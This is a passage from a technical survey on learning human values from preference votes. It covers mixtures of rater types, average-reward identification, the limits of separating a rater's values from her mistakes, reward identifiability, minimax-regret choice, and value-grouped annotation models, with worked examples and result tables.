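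Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, applies this argument to choices between lotteries. Pairwise choices are enough there because everyone prefers more money, which rules out people with exactly opposite preferences. Lin also shows that a compact formula for preferences doesn't guarantee identification. In weighted expected utility, which adds a weight for each prize to the usual calculation, choices identify the distribution of preferences with three prizes, but not always with four or more.

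Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result under a different restriction in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. They assume that raters' scores for the answers follow a joint normal distribution, in which people who like one answer may tend to like another. Pairwise votes can't reveal these correlations, but best-of-three choices can, for any number of answers. In a normal distribution, the correlation between preferring $a$ to $b$ and preferring $c$ to $d$ follows from how widely raters differ on the other pairs. No such rule holds for unrestricted preference orders, which is why Fishburn's example requires linked choices.

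### An algorithm that fits types of rater

To find groups in practice, Chidambaram and colleagues assume that there are $K$ types of rater and train one language model for each. They use direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on votes without first fitting a separate reward model. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, repeats two steps. It first computes the probability that each rater $i$ belongs to each type $k$:

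$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(v_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(v_{ij})},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of the type's share of raters and $P_k(v_{ij})$ is the probability that its model gives to the rater's $j$-th vote. The algorithm then sets each $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{i,k}$ over raters and retrains each type's model on all the votes, weighted by $\gamma_{i,k}$.

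Linking votes from the same rater helps because their probabilities multiply. Suppose two types of rater are equally common, and the first type's model gives each of a rater's votes a probability of 0.8 while the second's gives 0.4. The probability that the rater belongs to the first type is 0.67 after one vote and 0.89 after three. Even if best-of-three choices identify the types in a population, one choice may be only weak evidence of a rater's type.

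The team tested the algorithm on simulated raters with three personalities. Thirty percent of the raters liked phrases that express openness and extraversion and disliked those that express neuroticism. Another 30% had the opposite weights, and the remaining 40% liked phrases that express conscientiousness and agreeableness. Each rater made one choice from two or three phrases. The table shows how accurately the models predicted each personality's choices.

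| Training | Open, extraverted | Opposite weights | Conscientious, agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types known in advance | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Asking for the best of three phrases improved predictions for the two opposite personalities, as the theory suggests, but accuracy remained far below what was possible when the types were known. Some of the improvement may come simply from the extra information, since each choice gives the results of two comparisons.

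In another test, 1,500 simulated raters each answered 32 survey questions, following the answer patterns of Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. Averaged over the four countries, accuracy was 73.0% with one model for everyone, 73.5% with EM-DPO and 74.0% when the developer knew each rater's country. EM-DPO had little room to improve accuracy here, because even knowing the true countries raised it by only one percentage point. For each country or personality, the team reported the accuracy of whichever fitted model suited it best, which favours methods that train several models.

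### Interchangeable labels and the number of groups

The numbering of the groups is arbitrary, so a model with four groups has 24 equivalent numberings, and different random starts may produce different ones. Averaging a rater's group probabilities over such runs can therefore be meaningless. For example, if two runs find the same two groups but number them in reverse, a rater with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one run will have 0.1 and 0.9 in the other. Both probabilities average to 0.5, so the rater would appear to have no clear group.

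To avoid this, a developer can match the groups between runs by their predictions before comparing them. Another option is to compute the probability that two raters, $i$ and $j$, belong to the same group:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_{i,k}\,\gamma_{j,k}.$$

$s_{ij}$ doesn't depend on how the groups are numbered. If it changes a lot between runs that fit the votes equally well, the votes don't determine whether raters $i$ and $j$ belong to the same group. Chidambaram and colleagues note that their algorithm is sensitive to its starting point, so it is advisable to run it from several. The clusters of value profiles in Sorensen's experiments need the same check.

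The number of groups is also uncertain because a group with 40% of the raters can be split into two groups of 20% with identical preferences without changing any predicted vote. The data therefore cannot show that there are three groups rather than four unless the developer rules out duplicates. If preferences vary continuously, a larger dataset may also keep supporting more groups.

Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of groups by testing several group counts on validation data. The reward margin, which measures how strongly a model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, peaked or nearly levelled off at four groups on both datasets, although the personality data came from three types. Accuracy showed no clear trend.

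For a stricter check, the developer can hold back some of each rater's votes, assign the rater to groups using the rest, and test whether adding a group improves predictions of the held-back votes. The developer can also simulate votes from a fitted three-group model and run the whole procedure on them. If the procedure often selects four groups, finding four in the real data is little evidence of a fourth kind of rater.

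The number of linked votes per rater limits how many groups the data can identify. If every rater votes once on each of the same two pairs, the results give three independent numbers, which are the share of raters choosing the first answer in each pair and the share choosing it in both. A model with two groups has five unknowns, namely the size of one group and each group's probability of choosing the first answer in each pair. With three pairs, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns. Without further assumptions, identifying two groups therefore requires at least three linked votes per rater, though three may not be enough.

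### Choosing one answer for everyone

A developer who needs a single chatbot may not care which group each rater belongs to. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue that the natural goal is then the highest average reward across raters. Each group's rewards have their own free constant, so a rule such as "choose the answer whose lowest reward across groups is highest" could pick a different answer if one group's constant changed. The answer with the highest average stays the same, because changing a constant shifts every answer's average by the same amount.

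As in Aiyer and Shao's chatbot example, votes can point away from the highest average. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types score summaries of different lengths:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average but beats each of the others with 50.3% of the vote. Standard training on these votes ranks answers by their chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative, so it puts the medium summary first. That ranking can also depend on the mix of alternatives in the dataset. In a study of 1,519 survey questions, Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each alternative appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

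No method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous pairwise votes. One version of the proof adds a large group of indifferent raters. Suppose everyone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 by one unit, so answer 1 gets 73% of the vote. Now make 90% of the raters indifferent and multiply the preferences of the other 10% by ten. The average difference is still one unit, but the vote is 55–45. With 99% indifferent and the other preferences multiplied by 100, it is 50.5–49.5. The same construction for a population that prefers answer 2 gives 49.5–50.5. However many votes a method uses, some pair of populations like these will be almost impossible to distinguish by their votes, although one prefers answer 1 by an average of one unit and the other prefers answer 2 by the same amount.

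In this construction, unlimited votes would still reveal the right direction. The summaries show that unlimited votes can also favour the wrong answer.

### What linked votes add

Two votes from each rater allow a partial correction. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average difference in reward between two answers and $V$ its variance across raters. The share of votes for the first answer is approximately

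$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

Standard training leaves out the second term. Shirali and colleagues estimate $V$ from $J$, the probability that the same rater would choose the first answer in two independent votes, and $p$, the answer's overall share:

$$V \approx \frac{J - p^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}.$$

For the medium and long summaries, $\bar\Delta$ is −0.33, so a model without the correction would predict that the medium one gets 41.7% of the vote instead of 50.3%. Using the estimate of $V$ from linked votes, 1.76, raises the predicted share to 45.3%, while using the true variance, 3.56, would raise it to 48.9%. The formula underestimates the variance because it treats the logistic curve as a straight line. This may help explain why corrections stronger than the theory recommends worked better in the team's simulations.

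The linked votes can be about different questions. The method trains a model to predict the probability of two choices by one person, then applies it to the case where both choices are about the same pair. Unless some raters repeat a question, the estimate depends on how well the model generalizes to a case missing from its training data.

If a rater of every type votes on every pair, the developer can learn the average reward exactly by keeping only the unanimous votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model with $m$ equally common types, the first answer wins a share $\sigma(m\bar\Delta)$ of these. The three types agree about the medium and long summaries only 9% of the time, but when they agree, they choose the medium one 27% of the time, which correctly shows that its average reward is lower.

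Discarding 91% of the votes wastes most of the data, but Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any training objective that learns the best chatbot directly from such votes, without separate reward models, must ignore every disagreement. They also tested the unanimous-vote method on chatbot answers with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. Reward models trained this way agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on anonymous votes. The team drew new votes on each training pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison does not account for the data lost by discarding votes.

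Training a reward model for each type of rater and averaging the models' scores would also use the disagreements, but the developer would first have to know which raters belong to which type.

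## Telling a rater's values from a rater's mistakes

In the earlier examples, raters made mistakes at random, so their values still decided which answer won most of their votes. Other mistakes are systematic. Suppose a rater picks a fluent answer with a factual error over a plain, correct one. She may value fluency, or she may value truth and have missed the error. If fluent writing regularly leads her to overlook errors, more votes of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

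### The same votes with different beliefs

Let $b_1$ be the probability the rater gives to the fluent answer being correct, and $b_2$ the probability she gives to the plain one. If she puts a weight $w_F$ on fluency and $w_T$ on truth, the fluent answer's score exceeds the plain one's by

$$w_F + w_T\,(b_1 - b_2).$$

A rater with $w_F = 1$ and $w_T = 0$ picks the fluent answer 73% of the time, whatever she believes. A rater with $w_F = 0$ and $w_T = 2$ does the same if she thinks the fluent answer is 90% likely to be correct and the plain one 40% likely, because $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. With those beliefs, even a rater who dislikes fluency, with $w_F = -1$ and $w_T = 4$, would pick the fluent answer just as often.

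Suppose the developer shows her the error, along with a source that confirms the plain answer, and asks again. If she accepts both, $b_1$ becomes 0 and $b_2$ becomes 1. The first rater still picks the fluent answer 73% of the time, but the second now picks it only 12% of the time. If the developer considers only these two raters and thinks they are equally likely, one switch to the plain answer raises the probability that she values truth from 0.5 to 0.77. Three such switches on different pairs raise it to 0.97.

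This test relies on assumptions about how the rater responds to corrections. A rater who values truth but distrusts the source of the correction will keep choosing the fluent answer, and a rater who values fluency may switch because she thinks the developer wants her to. The developer can check for this second problem by sometimes pointing out a slip too trivial to justify switching.

### Every reward fits some planner

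Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. A person's policy $\pi$ lists what they would do in every situation. A reward function $R$ gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers all of the person's reasoning, including false beliefs and biases. Behaviour reveals only the result of combining the two:

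$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Even an observer who knows the whole policy $\pi$ cannot rule out any reward function. A planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function fits the behaviour perfectly, whichever $R$ it is paired with.

The policy includes what the rater does after seeing the error, so the theorem also covers her second vote. Asking her again separated two explanations only because the developer had assumed how corrections change her beliefs. Without that assumption, her votes could also mean that she still values fluency and gives in to corrections.

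Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar case in poker. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, and Bob has been playing confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but each leads to the same call when paired with the corresponding belief. In practice, people would try to tell which she wants by watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but they would still rely on assumptions about how she thinks.

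The paper also constructs three "degenerate" pairs that fit any behaviour. Applied to the rater, they are:

| Reward | Planner | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every answer | Returns her actual votes whatever the reward | She values nothing and votes out of habit |
| 1 for each answer she picks, 0 for the others | Picks the answer with the highest reward | She values whatever she picks and never makes a mistake |
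| −1 for each answer she picks, 0 for the others | Picks the answer with the lowest reward | She dislikes whatever she picks and always chooses badly |

A developer who accepted the second pair would train a chatbot to write fluent falsehoods, and one who accepted the third would train it to give the answers the rater rejects.

Any realistic explanation also has a reversed version that fits the votes equally well. The reversed planner $-p$ is defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. If $(p, R)$ fits the votes, then so does $(-p, -R)$, because the two minus signs cancel. A rater who values truth and sometimes misses errors therefore casts exactly the same votes as one who values falsehood, tries to avoid what she values, and sometimes misses errors.

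### Why the simplest pair need not be right

A natural response is to choose the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument against this response has three steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward outputs the policy. A program for any pair that fits is therefore almost a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
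2. Each degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so its length is close to the minimum.
3. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs, so a realistic pair and its reverse have almost the same length.

They also argue, without a proof, that realistic pairs are longer than degenerate ones, because a realistic pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains what people would pay, but not how much of that price is a mistake. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. A pair that separates values from mistakes therefore needs information that the policy doesn't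 contain.

A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit in its program. If the realistic pair is ten bits longer than a degenerate one, the prior makes it 1,024 times less probable. Observing more of the person's behaviour doesn't change this ratio, because both pairs predict all of it.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the realistic pair is the shortest, but only if they already knew which pair that was. Armstrong and Mindermann find that counting the running time of programs doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not combinations that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

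### Assumptions about how people err

Philosophers have studied an older form of this problem. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis limited the possible interpretations with principles, such as that an interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires we would have in his place, and that these should make his behaviour reasonable. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis called his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic" because Karl is not a unique being. A developer can similarly use knowledge of other people's mistakes to interpret one rater's votes.

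Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative assumptions" and argue that they can't be learned from observation alone. People often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, so they must share some of these assumptions.

Most methods for inferring rewards from behaviour assume that people choose the best action, or that they are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often. The Bradley-Terry model makes the second assumption about votes. Neither assumption allows for systematic mistakes, and a model that assumes the wrong kind of mistake can also mislead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A model that instead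 attributes the delay to overvaluing immediate rewards could conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies raters who see only part of what an AI system does. Even when the developer knows what the raters can see, several reward functions may fit their feedback, so the developer may not be able to tell which one reflects their values. Taking the raters' limited view into account still improved performance in a small test.

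A known bias can also make values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. But the observer has to know the person is optimistic, because someone who values the rewards enough to accept the danger could behave the same way.

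*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a biased user in one environment who behaves the same way as an unbiased user in a rescaled environment. Passive observation can't distinguish the two, which is a reason to intervene, as the developer did by showing the rater her error.

### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner without being told the bias. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving through grid-shaped mazes with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some were impatient, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the 12 also chose their actions partly at random.

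The team tried two assumptions to get around the impossibility theorem. In the first version, the network learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, no rewards were known, but the network began as a near-optimal planner because the team assumed that people are roughly competent. The team then measured how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

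| How the method obtained its planner | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed that people are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it from examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it from a near-optimal starting point | 86.4% |
| Learned it with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The last method inferred almost worthless rewards, but it was often the best at predicting behaviour. When the team moved the walls and left the rewards in place, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 63.6% for the method with a near-optimal starting point. A developer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would pick the one that inferred worse rewards. The last method also scored the same 2.6% for all 12 kinds of people, which suggests that its inferred rewards didn't depend on whose behaviour it was given. This would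 happen if the network's predictions didn't depend on the rewards, as with the planner in the first degenerate pair.

The learned planner was also less accurate than an exact algorithm. For the optimal person, an exact planner that assumed optimality recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, while the network trained with known rewards reached 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of learning biases, but that depends on the kind of person. The exact planner scored at least 87.5% for everyone who acted without noise, even when its assumption about their bias was wrong, but only 8.7% for the person who was optimal apart from noise. These results come from simulations, so they aren't evidence about how well the approach would work with real people.

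Later work has continued to use tasks with a known goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites research that used such tasks to estimate how noisy people's choices are, or what they believe about the effects of their actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a server in a game who earns 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is known, the server's choices can reveal their beliefs, if those beliefs have a simple enough form.

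A developer could do the same with the rater by paying her to pick the correct answer in some pairs. If she still picks fluent falsehoods 73% of the time, her mistakes alone can explain her ordinary votes. If she picks them only 20% of the time, her ordinary votes seem to reflect something besides truth. But payment may also make her check facts more carefully. Shah and colleagues' method likewise depends on people planning the same way across similar tasks, which they describe as a strong assumption.

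### What a correct planner leaves open

Knowing the planner doesn't always determine the reward. Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data the same, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose. They let the reward $R(s,a,s')$ depend on the situation $s$, the action $a$ and the situation $s'$ that follows. One important change is potential shaping:

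$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each situation and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose a conversation can include a clarifying question, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). If $\Phi$ is 5 just after the question and 0 elsewhere, asking the question earns 5 extra points and the next step loses them. Every complete conversation has the same total as before, so votes between complete conversations don't change. Votes between fragments can reveal the difference, because a fragment that ends just after the question keeps the extra 5 points.

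| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Choices of an optimal person | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Choices of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's outcomes without changing its average |
| Noisy votes between complete episodes | Potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every starting point, and changes to steps that never occur |
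| Noisy votes between fragments of any length | Changes to impossible steps only |

The last row applies even to the free constant in Bradley-Terry scores, because the fragments can differ in length. The result for noisily rational choices is close to an older one from economics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents this for rewards that don't depend on the next situation. In that case, behaviour identifies the reward up to a potential.

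Skalse and colleagues show that most of this ambiguity is harmless if the developer wants the best policy for the same environment, but it can matter when the environment changes. Suppose a clarifying question pleases half of users and annoys the other half. One reward function gives 4 for a pleased user and −2 for an annoyed one, and another reverses these numbers. Both give the question an average value of 1, so a noisily rational person would ask it equally often under either. If the chatbot then moves to a group in which 90% of users like clarifying questions, the average is 3.4 under the first reward function and −1.4 under the second. If not asking is worth 0, the best policy is to ask under the first function and not to ask under the second. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's outcome probabilities change, the learned reward may give that action any average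 value. In this example, letting raters compare conversations that end with pleased and annoyed users would distinguish the two reward functions.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely optimal or noisily rational. Their results therefore describe the ambiguity that remains after the developer has found the right planner.

### Judging outcomes and judging decisions

Random errors in votes can be useful because they show how strongly a rater prefers one outcome to another. In the standard preference model, raters prefer whichever behaviour earned the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that this model can fail without random errors.

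In a version of their example, a chatbot can give a cautious answer worth 0 or a bold answer that is right half the time. A wrong bold answer is worth −10, and a right one is worth either 11 or 9. Either way, a rater who never makes random errors prefers right bold answers to cautious ones, and cautious ones to wrong bold ones. But the average value of a bold answer is 0.5 if a right one is worth 11 and −0.5 if it is worth 9, so her votes don't show whether the chatbot should be bold.

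Random errors solve this in theory. Under the logistic formula, correct bold answers beat cautious ones 99.998% of the time if they are worth 11 more, and 99.988% of the time if they are worth 9 more. But telling these two cases apart would take tens of thousands of votes.

Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge decisions instead of outcomes. In their model, raters prefer the behaviour with less regret, which is the expected reward lost by not taking the best action at each step. If a correct bold answer is worth 11, being bold is the better decision, so the rater prefers a bold answer to a cautious one even when the bold answer turns out wrong. If a correct bold answer is worth 9, she prefers the cautious one. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited votes of this kind always identify the optimal policies.

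This model predicted people's votes better than the standard one in a simulated delivery task, and led to better policies. But it assumes raters can recognise a good decision, and a rater who misses factual errors often can't.

Confusing the two models would also distort the inferred values. If raters judge decisions and a right bold answer is worth 11, they will prefer wrong bold answers to cautious ones. A developer who fits the standard model to those votes will conclude that a wrong answer is worth more than a cautious one.

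### Choosing for the worst remaining reward

Sometimes the developer has to act before finding out which reward is right. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option $x$ whose largest possible loss is smallest:

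$$\min_{x}\;\max_{r \in I}\; L(r, x),$$

where $I$ is the identified set of rewards and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. When the developer is choosing a policy, the loss is the shortfall from the best policy, so this is the minimax regret rule that Manski recommends.

Suppose the rater's votes are consistent with two possible rewards, one for fluency and one for truth. The chatbot can give a fluent answer without checking the facts, a plain answer it has checked, or an edited version of the plain answer that reads better but is less precise.

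| Answer | Value if she values fluency | Value if she values truth | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, unchecked | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Plain, checked | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Checked and edited | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The rule picks the edited answer, which is 3 points worse than the best answer under either reward. The developer can't lose more than 3 points, but is certain to lose that much. If other evidence made it 90% likely that the rater values truth, the plain answer would be worth 9.2 on average and the edited one only 7. The rule would still pick the edited answer, because it ignores such evidence unless the evidence eliminates one of the rewards.

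The free constant doesn't affect this choice, because adding the same number to every value in a column leaves the losses unchanged. The relative scale of the two rewards does affect it. If every value in the truth column were ten times larger, the largest losses would be 100, 8 and 30, and the rule would pick the plain answer.

Lazzati and Metelli also use the largest loss to measure how much the data leave unsettled. In a simulation, they estimated how strongly a person preferred one driving policy to another, based on six pieces of feedback. The true difference was 0.39, but the feedback was consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02, so it didn't show which policy the person preferred. Choosing the midpoint, 0.20, limited the possible error to 0.82, whereas a reward picked arbitrarily from the identified set could have been wrong by 1.64. When the largest loss is too high, the developer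 needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on which planners the developer has ruled out. If the reversed truth reward is still possible, the values in the truth column can also be 0, −10 and −7, and the largest loss from the edited answer rises from 3 to 7. If every reward is possible, a result that Armstrong and Mindermann cite implies that every policy risks at least half of the largest possible loss. To get a useful guarantee, the developer has to make an assumption that excludes the reversed reward, for example that the rater usually picks the answer she prefers when she knows the facts.

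## Asking raters for reasons and other extra information

When a rater's votes fit several value sets, the developer can ask the rater for reasons or collect other auxiliary information, meaning anything observed about a rater or an item besides the annotations. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, use such information to sort annotations into groups that are meant to reflect different values. Their model makes a separate prediction for each group. For a polite claim that demeans a social group, it could predict "toxic" for people with value set A, who object to demeaning social groups, and "fine" for people with value set B, who object to crude language.

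What we can learn about raters from the groups depends on where the information came from. A reason that the rater wrote is new evidence, but a reason that a language model inferred from the rater's labels adds only the model's own assumptions to those labels.

### Three ways of grouping annotations

Parappan and Henao sometimes group annotations by their written rationales, using an algorithm that puts texts with similar meanings together. They also group annotations using experts' lists of values, such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and benevolence. On other datasets, they use raters' self-reported age, gender, ethnicity or region. An annotation can belong to several groups at once.

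The model converts an item $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x)$ and learns a vector $v_k$ for each group $k$. For an annotation that belongs to the groups in $S$, it computes

$$f = e(x) + \sum_{k \in S} v_k,$$

and a small neural network turns $f$ into a probability for each label. With two possible labels, training minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{CE}(y_{ij}, \hat p_{ij}) + \lambda_1 \sum_k \alpha_k\, \mathrm{KL}(P_k \,\|\, Q_k) + \lambda_2 \sum_k \lVert v_k \rVert^2.$$

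The first term, the cross-entropy, is large when the model gives a low probability to the actual label $y_{ij}$. The last term keeps the group vectors small. The middle term, for calibration, compares $P_k$, the share of positive labels in group $k$, with $Q_k$, the share of the model's predictions for that group that are above $P_k$. If 30% of a group's labels are "toxic", the term is zero when 30% of the predictions for that group are above 0.3. The weight $\alpha_k$ is larger for groups whose labels differ more from the dataset as a whole. For votes between two answers, Parappan and Henao drop the calibration term and instead learn a number for each group that sets how confident the predictions for that group are.

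GPT-4o summarised the groups of written rationales that the algorithm found, and a psychologist chose the largest number of groups whose summaries were all distinct. Rationales about duties were split into three groups, which expressed ethics of care, preventing harm, and dignity and autonomy. With four groups, the themes of care and harm began to repeat. This procedure produces groups that a reader can tell apart, but it doesn't test whether raters fall into three groups, because the psychologist judged summaries of the rationales rather than the raters' labels.

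The next table compares the model with two baselines that ignore the groups, one trained on all the labels and the other on only the majority label for each item. The main score is AUC, except for HH-RLHF, where it is the share of votes predicted correctly. The minority score covers only labels that differ from the majority. When there are two possible labels, it is the average probability the model gave to the minority label.

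| Dataset and source of groups | Score with groups | Without groups | Majority labels only | Minority score with groups | Minority score without groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValuePrism duties, rationales | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| ValuePrism rights, rationales | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| ValuePrism, Schwartz's values | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| HH-RLHF, seven expert values | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
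| DICES, social background | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| D3CODE, social background | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The groups improved the main score on every dataset and also improved calibration. When Parappan and Henao plotted observed label frequencies against predicted probabilities, the average slope across groups was between 0.96 and 1.03, where 1 is ideal. Without groups, the slope was between 0.53 and 0.95.

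### Who supplied the information

The ValuePrism results are weak evidence about human raters, because GPT-4 wrote the rationales. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report that people wrote the 31,000 situations, and GPT-4 then listed the values, rights and duties that bear on each one, explained their relevance, and marked whether each supports or opposes the action. People then checked a tenth of the data, and all three checkers approved 91% of the values, rights and duties and 87% of the "support" or "oppose" labels. Their approval shows that GPT-4's text was plausible, but none of the rationales explains a checker's own choice.

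The design of ValuePrism also helps explain why the groups improved predictions. Honesty opposes telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, whereas concern for the friend's well-being supports it. The situation alone doesn't show which of these values the next label refers to. In testing, Parappan and Henao's model picks the group from the rationale attached to the label it has to predict, and that rationale is a strong clue to the value. A developer predicting a rater's label for a new comment wouldn't have that rationale yet.

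For the version with Schwartz's values, GPT-4o assigned the values after reading GPT-4's rationale and explanation. Psychologists judged 93% of 1,000 assignments correct. But an explanation such as "it may be better to tell the truth" reveals that honesty opposes the lie, so the assigned values may contain some information about the labels.

The value labels for HH-RLHF don't come from its raters either. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, had five researchers assign one of seven values, such as information seeking or civility, to each of 6,501 texts, and then trained a classifier to label the rest. People who checked 500 of the classifier's labels found 84% correct. The labels describe what a text is about, so a rater who chose an answer labelled "information seeking" may have chosen it for another reason, such as its tone. The classifier also labelled the chosen and rejected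 answers separately, so if pairs are grouped by the chosen answer's label, the group can partly reveal which answer the rater chose.

Only DICES and D3CODE base their groups on information from the raters, who reported their own backgrounds. Background can improve predictions without revealing anyone's values. Suppose 60% of raters in one region and 40% in another hold A, and the rest hold B. If they label only crude insults and harmless remarks, both regions give the same labels, so grouping by region won't reveal the difference. If other data do reveal it, knowing a rater's region changes the probability that they hold A to 0.6 or 0.4, which is still just the share of raters in that region who hold A. The theorems on auxiliary variables likewise require groups whose values differ in suitable ways.

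Averages can also hide minorities within a group. On D3CODE, which records only gender, age and region, the minority score was lower with groups than without. It fell during training as the model became better calibrated to each group. Parappan and Henao attribute this to groups whose members hold contrasting views, which the calibration averages out.

### What a written reason adds

Suppose the toxicity rater marks a crude insult against a group as toxic and explains, "It puts down a whole group of people." If value sets A and B are equally likely beforehand, the label alone leaves the probability of A at 0.5. If 80% of raters with A and 30% of raters with B would mention the group, the explanation raises that probability to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73. Three such explanations of different insults, written independently, raise it to 0.95.

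Parappan and Henao suggest that when a dataset has no rationales, a language model could infer them from a rater's labels. Let $t$ be such a rationale, written by a model that has seen only the items $x$ and labels $y$. Then

$$P(v \mid x, y, t) = P(v \mid x, y)$$

for every value set $v$, because raters with A and raters with B who gave the same labels would get the same rationales equally often. A developer who treated the inferred rationale as the rater's own would wrongly raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.73. The profile encoder has this limitation too. Inferred rationales may still improve predictions if the language model knows how common certain values are in the population, but that knowledge belongs in the prior.

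A developer can estimate the 80% and 30% by asking some raters for reasons and then showing them polite claims that demean a group. If half of all raters hold A, those whose reasons mentioned the group should mark 68% of these claims as toxic, and the others should mark 28%. If raters' reasons had nothing to do with their values, both figures would be 50%.

### Choices and motivations in an energy survey

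*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) analyses reasons that people wrote themselves. In 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents about its future energy policy. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options, such as letting the municipality take the lead or letting residents organise things themselves. They could also explain their choices, and 876 of them wrote 3,229 explanations. Four annotators marked the values mentioned in these explanations. Liscio and colleagues used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

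To rank a participant's values from the points alone, they made a table of which values are relevant to which options. A value counts as relevant to an option if at least 20 motivations, counted across all participants, mentioned it for that option. A value's score is the total points that the participant gave to the options it is relevant to.

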